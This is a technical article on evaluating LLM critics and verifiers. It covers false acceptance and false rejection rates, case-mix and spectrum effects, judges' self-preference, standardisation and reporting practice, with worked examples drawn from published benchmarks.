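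Suppose Critic L judges steps, with its usual FRR of 5% and FAR of 40%. It accepts a response with ten correct steps 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time, so its response FRR is 40%. If the response has six correct steps followed by four flawed ones, L accepts it 0.95⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 2% of the time. The same verdicts therefore give L a strong acceptance bias on steps and a strong rejection bias on these responses.

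Response-level scoring also counts it as a success when L rejects a flawed response by accident. Suppose that nine steps are correct and only the tenth is flawed. Of all such responses, L rejects about 75%, including about 15% where it misses the flaw and wrongly flags a correct step.

In practice, a critic's verdicts on different steps are not independent. If they were, GPT-5's step-level FRR would give a response FRR of about 44% for ten correct steps, but the actual figure was 14.3%. Its false flags probably cluster in a few responses, and some fall on correct steps in responses that are flawed anyway. Missed flaws cluster too. The flawed responses contain about five flawed steps each, so with independent verdicts GPT-5 would accept fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, but it accepted 6.3%. This makes sense, because a critic that misses an error is less likely to flag the steps that follow from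 it. Claude Sonnet 4 raised so few false flags that its FRR was almost the same for whole responses as for steps, and it kept its acceptance bias.

The same accumulation happens when a critic checks a proof several times, or in pieces, and rejects it if it objects even once. In *Pessimistic Verification*, switching from a single reading to this kind of checking raised GPT-5-mini's FRR on IMO-GradingBench from 8.3% to 15.0% and lowered its FAR from about 34% to 18.4%. The measured acceptance bias fell from about 26 points to 3.

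Barkallah and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, on Hard2Verify. They ran it eight times and counted a step as flagged if any run flagged it. The model caught about 90% of the flawed steps, both when it read the proofs directly and when it first rewrote them as self-contained modules. GPT-5 caught 78.7%, but pooling eight runs this way would raise any critic's detection rate. Rewriting the proofs cut the number of false flags per proof by 28%. Barkallah and colleagues report precision rather than FRR, so it is harder to compare the model's false flags with GPT-5's.

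The direction of the bias on whole proofs also depends on how evaluators turn verdicts into a decision. In Pandit and colleagues' results, gpt-oss-120B had a response FRR of 11.9% and a FAR of 20.3%. With the method proposed in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, the same model rejected 83.2% of the flawed Hard2Verify proofs and none of the correct ones, giving a FAR of 16.8% and an FRR of 0%. But there were only about 40 correct proofs, so the true FRR could still be several percent.

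### Rejecting a solution versus finding its flaw

ProcessBench's rule that a critic must name the first wrong step guards against accidental success. But a critic that fails this test has not necessarily accepted the solution. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) separates three kinds of mistake on these benchmarks: accepting a flawed solution, flagging the wrong step in a flawed solution, and rejecting a correct solution. Only the first is a false acceptance, so:

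100% − accuracy on flawed solutions = FAR + share of flawed solutions rejected at the wrong step

If we treat one minus the accuracy on flawed solutions as the FAR, we can see an acceptance bias where there is none. Suppose Critic E has an FRR of 20%, rejects 80% of flawed solutions, and correctly locates the error in 60% of those it rejects. Its accuracy on flawed solutions is 48%, so we would take its FAR to be 52%, which is 32 points above its FRR. Its actual FAR is 20%, the same as its FRR.

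On the OlympiadBench subset of ProcessBench, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 1.5% of the correct solutions and located the error in 32.4% of the flawed ones. Treating the remaining 67.6% as a FAR would be misleading, because it would imply that the model accepted flawed solutions 45 times as often as correct ones. The model almost certainly rejected nearly all solutions and often named the wrong step.

Hard2Verify makes it possible to separate detection from location. Pandit and colleagues also checked whether the first step a critic flagged was the first wrong one. The shares below follow from their published scores and describe the same verdicts as the table above:

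| Critic | Correct responses rejected (FRR) | Flawed responses accepted (FAR) | Flawed, rejected at the wrong step | Flawed, rejected at the right step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **GPT-5** | 14.3% | 6.3% | 25.9% | 67.7% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 19.0% | 9.5% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| **gpt-oss-120B** | 11.9% | 20.3% | 28.5% | 51.3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 2.4% | 41.1% | 34.8% | 24.1% |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B** | 44.4% | 22.0% | 50.0% | 28.0% |

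For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Qwen reward model, the FAR is lower than the FRR. If we counted rejections at the wrong step as false acceptances, all three would seem to have an acceptance bias. The Qwen model would appear to miss 72% of flawed responses, although it accepted only 22% of them.

ProcessBench's published accuracies still put an upper limit on the FAR. On OlympiadBench, QwQ-32B-Preview located 61.4% of the errors, so its FAR was at most 38.6%. It rejected 45.4% of the correct solutions, so it was biased toward rejection even if it accepted every flawed solution whose error it failed to locate.

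The results for o1-mini on Omni-MATH are less conclusive. Its FRR was 8.3% and its FAR was at most 25.2%. On Hard2Verify, rejections at the wrong step made up about 80% of GPT-5's location failures and 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's. If o1-mini's share was in that range, its FAR was between 5% and 14%, so it could be higher or lower than its FRR.

Naming the right step is an imperfect test of whether a critic identified the flaw. When a Hard2Verify proof overlooks a whole case, no single step contains the error, so the annotators mark the last step as wrong. A critic that flags an earlier step, where the proof sets up its cases, has found the flaw but gets no credit for locating it. A critic can also get credit for flagging the right step for a bad reason.

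For this reason, Barkallah and colleagues describe location as a proxy, and they built a small benchmark that also requires the right explanation. It has 16 research-level proofs in which expert referees identified 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read the proofs directly and 66% when it worked from rewritten versions. Another run of GPT-5.5 decided whether each explanation matched the referees', so these figures depend partly on the model's own judgment.

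Asking a critic to locate the first error can also change its verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 8 of the 42 correct Hard2Verify responses when it labelled every step. It rejected 20 when Pandit and colleagues asked it directly for the first wrong step, with the option of answering that there was none. GPT-5-Mini's rejections fell slightly, from 8 to 6. An FRR measured with one of these prompts should not be compared with a FAR measured with the other.

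## Why per-class error rates still change between test sets

Changing only the proportions of correct and flawed solutions in a test set leaves FAR and FRR the same in expectation, so evaluators often call them independent of prevalence. But evaluators usually change the base rate π by collecting new solutions, from a different model or a harder set of problems, and the new flaws may be easier or harder to spot. A change in a test set's case mix, the kinds of correct and flawed solutions it contains, can change both error rates even if every label is right.

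### Spectrum effects in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats a test's sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable" for practical purposes, but notes that study design and population can make them vary with prevalence. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, think doctors and policymakers too often overlook this variation. They trace the idea to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of sick or healthy people. For example, a pregnancy test would look better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, which includes women in the earliest stages of pregnancy.

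In simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when many people were close to the diagnostic cut-off. When the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, the figures were 98% and 99%. In both cases 20% of people had the disease, so the difference came entirely from case mix.

Error rates also vary in real tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity.

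Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated 10,000 studies of 500 people each to find out what causes sensitivity and specificity to correlate with prevalence. When some patients were harder to diagnose but their share varied independently of prevalence, sensitivity had almost no correlation with prevalence (−0.004). The correlation was −0.60 when the same trait made people more likely to have the disease and made the disease harder to detect. Errors in the reference test, the medical equivalent of wrong labels, produced even stronger correlations, of about 0.86 for sensitivity and −0.94 or stronger for specificity.

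The strength of the model that wrote the solutions may well affect both the base rate and a critic's error rates.

### Problem difficulty and generator strength

Zhou and colleagues tested this with 15 models, each acting as both generator and critic, on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems from 12 benchmarks. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the generators solved it, then split the problems into four equal groups.

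The critics' TPR rose steadily as problems became easier, while their TNR showed no clear trend. Case studies suggest this is partly because critics often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on a hard problem they may reject a correct solution because their own answer is wrong. For two critics that reasoned at greater length, both TPR and TNR rose as problems became easier.

Comparing generators is harder because a strong generator makes most of its mistakes on hard problems. To separate generator strength from problem difficulty, Zhou and colleagues kept only the problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once. They compared one randomly chosen wrong answer per problem from each generator, and repeated the selection eight times.

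As a mathematics critic, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its FAR rose from 32% to 83% on the same problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions from weak generators contain contradictions, while those from strong generators follow consistently from an early mistake. Among correct solutions, most critics accepted more than 70% from almost every generator, and close to 100% from the strongest generators.

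Two other factors could contribute to the rise in FAR, but neither seems likely to explain all of it. Qwen2.5-72B may have favored the stronger generator's answers because the two models belong to the same family, but nearly all the critics showed the same pattern, including those from other families. Wrong labels could also contribute, because a strong generator makes few real mistakes, so any correct answers mislabelled as wrong would be a larger share of its "flawed" items. For mislabelling to explain the whole rise, though, at least three-quarters of the Qwen3-32B answers labelled wrong would have to be right. That is hard to believe, especially since Zhou and colleagues rechecked rejected answers with several other methods.

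The critics in this study date from 2024 and 2025. Newer critics may catch more of these errors, but newer generators may make subtler ones.

### When the base rate and FAR rise together

A stronger generator raises π and makes the remaining errors harder to detect. In data from real models, π and FAR can therefore rise together, even though neither is calculated from the other.

The table uses Qwen2.5-72B's two FARs. The base rates and an FRR of 5% are invented.

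| | π | FAR | Accuracy | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Weaker generator** | 30% | 32% | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| **Stronger generator, assuming the same FAR** | 80% | 32% | 89.6% | 92.2% |
| **Stronger generator, using its own FAR** | 80% | 83% | 79.4% | 82.1% |

With the stronger generator, the critic would raise the share of correct answers from 80% to only 82%. We would expect 92% if we measured the critic on the weaker generator and changed only the base rate. The critic's accuracy would still be three points higher than with the weaker generator, although it would miss 83% of the flaws instead of 32%. GPT-4o's verdicts on AIME 2025 solutions, discussed earlier, showed a similar pattern.

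This is a problem for any calculation that combines a new base rate with old error rates, including expected cost and precision. In reinforcement learning, for example, an FAR measured on solutions from early in training may be much too low for solutions written later.

### When a model checks its own work

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* studies 37 models on nine datasets and compares how models check their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of other families. This comparison uses the 21 models that had been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Models that were better at solving problems had a higher FAR when they checked themselves or their own family, and a slightly lower FAR when they checked other families.

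The paper interprets this as a bias towards familiar solutions, but a smaller and harder set of flawed items could produce a similar pattern. A strong model checking its own solutions sees only a strong model's flaws, while many of the flaws it sees when checking other families come from weaker models. Zhou and colleagues' results show that this difference alone can change a critic's FAR by tens of points.

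The paper's results on post-training have the same weakness. Post-training raised the FAR of Qwen models checking their own solutions, but it also raised their accuracy as solvers, by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The trained models were therefore judging a different set of mistakes than the untrained models were.

A better test would hold the flawed solutions fixed and change only the critic. An analysis in the paper's appendix comes close. It measures the probability each critic assigns to each solver's text, then subtracts the solver's average across critics, which removes most of the difference between strong and weak solvers. Critics still had a higher FAR on solutions to which they assigned higher probability, both within and across families. This suggests that familiarity raises FAR, though critics that assign higher probability to all text may also accept more solutions in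 general.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, hold the question fixed instead. They face the same problem, although their results are not FARs because their judges choose between two answers. They measured how often a judge voted for its own inferior answer, then measured again with that answer replaced by another model's inferior answer to the same question. They count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

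About half of the earlier findings re-examined lost statistical significance under this test. On QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 30.0% and other models' wrong answers 6.5 points more.

Self-preference remained in some cases. The table shows results for four Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests for which three other models decided which answer was better.

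| Judge | Average vote for its own inferior answer | Difference from other models' inferior answers (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The larger judges voted for their own inferior answers less often, but the part of that rate that depended on authorship grew. Even that part may not be pure self-preference, because Roytburg and colleagues match the question and the outcome but not the kind of mistake. A larger model's mistakes may be subtler than those of the models substituted for it in the comparison.

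In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 judges decide whether outputs met requirements that a program could check. They then divided each judge's FAR on its own outputs by its average FAR on outputs from other families. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were significantly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, where the judges decided whether code would pass particular tests, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, gpt-oss-120B's was 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8.

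A ratio of 20 means GPT-5 accepted at most 5% of other families' failures, since its FAR on its own failures cannot exceed 100%. Those families included small models such as Gemma 3 4B, whose failures were probably easier to spot than GPT-5's. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after they control for difficulty, but the ratios above don't include that control. The published interval for GPT-5, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably also too narrow, because its calculation assumes that 5,685 tests from only 177 problems are independent.

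These studies make it likely that some models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. They also show that the raw difference between a critic's FAR on its own work and its FAR on other models' work is a poor measure of the size of this effect.

### Ways to build a balanced test set

Evaluators can build a test set with equal numbers of correct and flawed items in several ways, and the same critic's error rates can depend on the method.

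The simplest way to balance the classes is to discard items at random from the larger one. This leaves the expected FAR and FRR unchanged, but balancing each problem separately, as Zhou and colleagues did, changes them. Suppose a generator attempts an easy problem and a hard problem 64 times each, and is right 60 times on the easy one and 4 times on the hard one, so half of its answers are correct overall. A critic wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers to the easy problem and 40% of those to the hard one. Its FRR across all the answers is 7.2%, because nearly all the correct answers are to the easy problem. If the test set instead has four correct and four wrong answers per problem, the FRR is 22.5%, because both problems count equally.

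The base rate is 50% in both cases, but balancing by problem triples the FRR and makes an acceptance bias look smaller. The first figure can be useful for describing the critic's performance on the generator's actual output, and the second for giving each problem equal weight.

Evaluators who have too few flawed items can add solutions from a weaker generator, but this will usually lower the FAR. If half of the wrong solutions came from Llama-3.1-8B and half from Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B's FAR would be about 58%, compared with 83% if they all came from Qwen3-32B. Taking the correct solutions from a strong generator and the flawed ones from a weak generator is riskier still, because a critic could do well just by recognising the weaker model's style.

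Medical studies that recruit sick and healthy people from different places have a similar problem. In an invented example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study that compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. If a patient has a 10% chance of infection before the test, a positive result raises it to 78% using the first pair of figures and 50% using the second.

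A third method is to insert errors into correct solutions. Evaluators then know where each error is, and they can compare a critic's verdicts on the original and altered versions. But whoever inserts the errors also decides how hard they are to find. An obvious error will lower the FAR, while a small slip in a long proof could raise it. If the steps after the error stay the same, they may contradict it and make it easier to catch, as inconsistencies do in weak generators' solutions. To find out how much this matters, evaluators could give one critic inserted and natural errors on the same problems.

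Evaluators who need only a score at π = 0.5 can calculate it from the FAR and FRR on the original items, provided those include enough flawed items to measure FAR precisely.

### Standardising to a common case mix

Two studies of the same critic can report very different FARs because one includes more hard flaws. Suppose L accepts 20% of easy flaws and 70% of hard ones, while E accepts 10% and 35%. A test set with 60% easy and 40% hard flaws then gives their usual FARs of 40% and 20%.

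| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Study A (90% easy) | Study B (30% easy) | Common mix (60% easy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **FAR of L** | 20% | 70% | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| **FAR of E** | 10% | 35% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20% |

The same critic, L, has a FAR of 25% in Study A and 55% in Study B. E accepts half as many flaws of either kind as L does, but if Study A tested only L and Study B tested only E, L would look slightly better, at 25% against 27.5%.

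Standardising removes this difference. We calculate the FAR separately for each kind of flaw, then average the results using the same weights for both studies:

standardised FAR = (share of easy flaws in the common mix × FAR on easy flaws) + (share of hard flaws in the common mix × FAR on hard flaws)

With the 60:40 mix, L's FAR is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40% in both studies. The same method works for FRR, using groups of correct items. Any mix makes the comparison fair if both studies use it, but the most useful one resembles the work the critic will judge.

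The groups have to capture what makes items hard for critics. In Zhou and colleagues' data, problem difficulty would work well for grouping correct solutions, since it strongly affected TPR, but poorly for grouping flawed ones, for which the generator's strength mattered much more. Evaluators also shouldn't classify a flaw as hard because the critics under comparison missed it, since the groups would then depend on the results they are meant to help compare.

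Lu and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy by subgroup even when case mix is unrelated to prevalence, because a single overall figure can mislead. In their simulations, analysing subgroups separately with a model that allowed for errors in the reference test removed the false associations between accuracy and prevalence.

Standardising makes the result less precise. If Study A has 100 flawed solutions, only ten contain hard flaws, but those ten account for 40% of the weight in the standardised result. L's margin of error grows from about 8 points to about 12. If Study A had no hard flaws, we could compare the two critics only on easy ones.

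## Comparing published studies, and reporting so that others can compare

To compare two studies, readers need the FAR and FRR from each, but many papers report neither. Readers can often calculate them from the scores a paper does report, if it also gives the base rate π.

### Recovering the two rates

The most common pair of scores is accuracy (A) and F1. Suppose that "correct" is the positive class and that every figure is a fraction, so 80% is 0.80. Errors make up 1 − A of all items, so we can solve the F1 formula for the share of items that are correct and accepted:

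true-positive share = F1 × (1 − A) ÷ [2 × (1 − F1)]

TPR = true-positive share ÷ π

TNR = (A − true-positive share) ÷ (1 − π)

The last line works because accuracy counts only two kinds of item, accepted correct ones and rejected flawed ones.

At π = 0.9, Critic E has an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.878. These give a true-positive share of 0.72 and a true-negative share of 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. The TPR is therefore 0.72 ÷ 0.9 = 80% and the TNR is 0.08 ÷ 0.1 = 80%, as expected.

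Most papers round F1 to two decimals, though. With 0.88 in the formula, the true-positive share becomes 0.733 and the TNR drops to about 67%. Any F1 from 0.875 to 0.885 rounds to 0.88, and across that range the recovered TNR falls from 100% to 30%. The calculation divides by 1 − F1 and then by 1 − π, both of which are small here, and this greatly magnifies the rounding error. The recovered TPR varies much less, from 78% to 86%.

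A third decimal would narrow the possible TNR to between 77% and 84%. Reporting F1 for the rarer class would narrow it further. E's flaw-positive F1 at this base rate is 0.44, and swapping the two classes in the formula gives a TNR between 77% and 80%, even with F1 rounded to two decimals.

We can also use the formula to detect when a paper's F1 is not the one we assumed. E's balanced F1 is 0.80, and if we mistook it for the correct-positive score, we would get an impossible TNR of 400%.

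Balanced accuracy and balanced F1 together give the two rates without π. For GPT-4.1's verdicts on single proof steps, Pandit and colleagues report 56.2 and 24.7, which correspond to rates of 98.2% and 14.1%. The higher rate is the TPR, since the weaker critics accepted nearly every step.

### Critics that reject correct work

Two studies found critics with the opposite asymmetry, and both publish enough detail to check it.

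*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* gave five models more than 700 programming tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks. Each task had a correct function and a buggy one written for the same requirement, so π is 50% by design. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for both plus a corrected version of any function the model rejected. The table gives FAR and FRR on MBPP, the largest benchmark.

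| Model | Yes or no only (FAR, FRR) | With explanation (FAR, FRR) | With explanation and fix (FAR, FRR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **GPT-4o** | 3.7%, 35.9% | 0%, 74.1% | near 0%, 87.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 6.6%, 58.5% | 6.9%, 55.7% | 5.4%, 62.3% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 10.3%, 34.7% | 11.1%, 35.1% | 7.7%, 39.6% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 3.6%, 74.7% | 0.4%, 91.9% | 1.9%, 88.2% |
| **Mistral-Small-3.1-24B** | 5.3%, 60.9% | 7.1%, 47.8% | 4.3%, 74.3% |

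The false rejection rate was higher than the false acceptance rate in all but three of the 45 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. Those three were on QuixBugs, which has only 40 tasks. Changing the prompt affected GPT-4o the most. On MBPP, the longest prompt removed nearly all of its 19 false acceptances but added 267 false rejections. Asking Mistral for an explanation, however, lowered its false rejection rate by 13 percentage points.

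Some of these rejections may come from MBPP's brief task descriptions, which leave some behavior open, so a model could reject a reference function that follows a different interpretation. But of the models' explanations for their 4,190 false rejections, 48% claimed a logic error and another 14% cited a requirement that the task did not contain.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether a June 2023 version of GPT-4 could check its own solutions to puzzles and planning problems. Because the model is old, the results are now mostly of historical interest. The design is still useful because a program that makes no errors on these tasks supplied the labels, and the paper prints the counts. In Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, it colors the points of a network so that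 no two connected points match. Blocksworld requires a plan for stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names disguised.

| Task | Correct, flawed items | False acceptances | False rejections | FAR | FRR | Accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Game of 24** | 1,029, 3,071 | 320 | 213 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
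| **Graph coloring** | 118, 382 | 25 | 113 | 6.5% | 95.8% | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| **Blocksworld** | 155, 345 | 64 | 24 | 18.6% | 15.5% | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| **Mystery Blocksworld** | 103, 397 | 2 | 100 | 0.5% | 97.1% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

In graph coloring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 valid colorings and was less accurate than a critic that rejects everything. Its success rate fell from 16% to 2% when it revised its colorings until it accepted one or ran out of rounds. In Blocksworld, where the false rejection rate was lowest, the same procedure raised success from 40% to 55%.

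### Published results side by side

The table shows results from these two studies and earlier sections, converted to FAR and FRR, starting with the critics that lean most towards acceptance. Two rows come from the survey by Gupta and Joshi.

| Study and critic | Unit | Labels | π | Published scores | FAR | FRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Pandit and colleagues**, GPT-4.1 | Proof step | Experts | 58% | Balanced accuracy, balanced F1 | 85.9% | 1.8% |
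| **Jain and colleagues**, typical validator | Comment on a program | Experts | 92.5% | TPR, TNR | over 75% | under 4% |
| **Verification Mirage**, average of six models | Answer about a medical image | Reference answers | about 42% | Balanced accuracy, FAR | 73% | 16% |
| **Gupta and Joshi**, verifier on MATH-500 | Mathematics answer | Known answers | unknown | Errors as shares of all items | unknown | unknown |
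| **Zheng and colleagues**, o1-mini on Omni-MATH | Whole solution | Experts | 24% | Accuracy on each class | at most 25.2% | 8.3% |
| **Stechly and colleagues**, Blocksworld | Plan | Program | 31% | Counts | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| **Pandit and colleagues**, GPT-5 | Whole proof | Experts | about 21% | Balanced accuracy, balanced F1 | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| **Stechly and colleagues**, Game of 24 | Expression | Program | 25% | Counts | 10.4% | 20.7% |
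| ***VerifierBench***, GPT-6 Astra | Agent's solution | Audited programs | 31% | TPR, TNR | at most 5.4% | at most 32.6% |
| ***Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?***, GPT-4o, short prompt | Function | Reference code, inserted bugs | 50% | FAR, FRR | 3.7% | 35.9% |
| **Gupta and Joshi**, AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics response | Artificially corrupted flaws | unknown | FAR, FRR | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| ***Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?***, GPT-4o, longest prompt | Function | Reference code, inserted bugs | 50% | FAR, FRR | near 0% | 87.9% |
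| **Stechly and colleagues**, graph coloring | Coloring | Program | 24% | Counts | 6.5% | 95.8% |

The large asymmetries in both directions remain after conversion. FAR exceeds FRR by at least 55 points in the top three rows, while FRR exceeds FAR by more than 85 points in graph coloring and the longest code-review prompt.

In Game of 24, the direction of GPT-4's error asymmetry depends on whether one compares counts or rates. GPT-4 made more false acceptances (320) than false rejections (213), which suggests leniency. But because three-quarters of the expressions were wrong, its false rejection rate was twice its false acceptance rate.

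Readers cannot determine the direction of the error asymmetry from two rows of the table. The MATH-500 row would need a base rate, and in o1-mini's row, the published accuracy on flawed solutions also required the critic to locate the error.

Several rows also can't be ranked against each other. GPT-5 is biased toward accepting proof steps but toward rejecting whole proofs, so its row should not be compared with GPT-4.1's. In *VerifierBench*, the critics are programs that a model writes in advance, so the model doesn't read a solution before judging it. AceMath-7B-RM was tested on artificial flaws rather than natural ones.

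Even where the units match, the items and prompts differ. GPT-4o was one of Jain and colleagues' 14 validators, most of which accepted over 96% of the valid feedback. In the code-review study, GPT-4o rejected between a quarter and nearly nine-tenths of the correct functions, depending on the benchmark and prompt. Neither result measures how lenient GPT-4o is in general. A fair comparison of two critics needs the same items, or at least the same mix of cases.

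### What to report, and which mistakes it prevents

Medical researchers have had the same difficulty comparing studies, and many journals ask authors to follow STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests. The 2015 version has 30 items, and most of the practices below correspond to items on it.

Readers who have the counts for all four outcomes can calculate any score in this reference, at any base rate, without rounding problems. They can also find mistakes. Stechly and colleagues' error counts for Blocksworld add up to 88 of 500, which implies an accuracy of 82.4%, but the published accuracy is 71.8%. In the code-review study, the counts and rates imply 513 MBPP tasks for GPT-4o and 533 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the two models were not scored on quite the same items. The effect here is small, because even if GPT-4o had rejected the correct function in all 20 missing tasks, its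 FRR with the short prompt would be 38.3% instead of 35.9%.

A false positive rate can be either an FRR or an FAR, depending on which class a study treats as positive. *FinVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find errors in financial statements, treats "error" as the positive class, so Gemma 3 27B's false positive rate of 20.9% is an FRR. In the code-review study, a false positive rate is an FAR, so putting the two figures in one column would compare opposite mistakes.

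**Where the items came from.** A study should report which models wrote the solutions, whether the flaws are natural or inserted, and how many items the evaluators discarded. Without this information, readers may think a critic is strict when the flaws were just easy to catch. The medical equivalents in STARD are how researchers recruited the patients and how severe their disease was. *VerifierBench* lists the 45 of its 267 original tasks that it removed after checking the labels. In 35 of them, the program that supplied the labels had counted skipped tests as passed, so some failures were labeled "correct".

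*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a website. To check the benchmark's labels, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra review 195 outcomes without seeing the labels. The model agreed with the labels on 191 of the 192 outcomes it could resolve. This doesn't rule out flaws that both the labels and the model missed.

A study should report whether each item is a step or a whole solution, and whether it pooled all items or averaged the rates of separate tasks. *VerifierBench* averages across tasks, so multiplying its TPR by the total number of correct solutions does not give the number of those solutions accepted.

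An average can also hide how errors cluster. In the records that *VerifierBench* analyzed, 88–96% of each model's false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong. GPT-6 Astra's TPR of 67.4% therefore does not necessarily mean that each correct solution has about a one-in-three chance of rejection. Running each program on one solution known to be correct would expose the programs that reject everything. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) recommends this check for test suites written by language models, which accepted only 4–44% of correct code. It found that the check could separate suites with an FRR of at most 5% from suites with an FRR of 58–92%.

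**Scores for constant verdicts.** Seven of the 14 model runs in *FinVerBench* reported an error in every financial statement, so they caught 100% of the errors in every category but also flagged every clean statement. A reader who saw only the detection rates would rank these runs joint first. Printing the scores for "accept everything" and "reject everything" next to the results would show that they did no better than rejecting everything. It would also show that GPT-4's 72.4% in graph coloring was not a good score.

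GPT-4o's FRR on MBPP rose by 52 points when only the prompt changed, so readers need the prompt to know which critic a published error rate describes. Changing the threshold also changes the error rate, and evaluators who choose a threshold after seeing the results will make the critic look better than it is. Under STARD, authors should therefore report whether they set the threshold in advance.

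A checker's settings can affect its verdicts even when the checker is ordinary software rather than a language model. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested programs that compare a mathematics answer with a reference answer. Xin rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms, for example by adding a full stop, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers. Xin recommends reporting the checker's name, version and settings.

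### Intervals, sample sizes and tests

Each error rate needs its own interval, based on the number of items in its own class. The usual 95% margin for a rate *p* measured on *n* items is:

margin = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

A test set of 1,000 items with π = 0.925 contains 75 flawed ones. If a critic rejects 25% of them, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 75), or about 10 points, so the true TNR could plausibly be between 15% and 35%. Someone who used all 1,000 items as *n* would get a margin of less than 3 points and might report noise as a difference between two critics.

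This formula fails when a critic makes no errors or nearly none. If it rejects none of 40 correct items, the margin comes out as zero, as if we knew that the FRR was exactly 0%. The Wilson interval, which Xin uses throughout, avoids this:

interval = (*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²]) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*), where *z* = 1.96

If a critic rejects none of 40 correct items, the 95% confidence interval for its false rejection rate runs from 0% to about 9%. For a rate of 25% on 75 flawed items, the interval runs from 17% to 36%.

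Both formulas assume that verdicts are independent. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, one test suite checks all the solutions to a problem, so a suite with a wrong expected output can reject every correct solution. The paper therefore treats its sample as 164 or 378 problems, not as thousands of solutions, and calculates intervals by resampling whole problems. Ning and colleagues do the same with families of related tasks. Correlation between verdicts can widen the margin of error substantially. If the 75 flawed items came in groups of three, with a correlation of 0.5 between verdicts in the same group, the variance would double and the margin would grow from 10 points to 14.

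*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends that when evaluators correct a score using a critic's measured error rates, the score's interval should cover the uncertainty in those rates as well as in the test set. Fiedler adds that authors should state which sources of randomness an interval includes, such as the choice of items or repeated runs of the critic.

#### How many items of each class to label

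Suppose evaluators can afford 200 human labels and want to know how far apart FAR and FRR are. The variance of the difference is:

FAR × (1 − FAR) ÷ *n*(flawed) + FRR × (1 − FRR) ÷ *n*(correct)

It is smallest when the two class sizes are in the ratio √[FAR(1 − FAR)] to √[FRR(1 − FRR)]. The class with the error rate nearer 50% should therefore get more labels. For Critic L, the ratio is about 2.25 to 1.

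| Labelled items for L | Flawed | Correct | Margin for FAR − FRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Best split** | 138 | 62 | 9.8 points |
| **Even split** | 100 | 100 | 10.5 points |
| **Random sample at π = 0.9** | 20 | 180 | 21.7 points |

An even split is almost as good as the best one and doesn't require guessing the error rates beforehand. The random sample gives an estimate that is twice as uncertain with the same number of labels.

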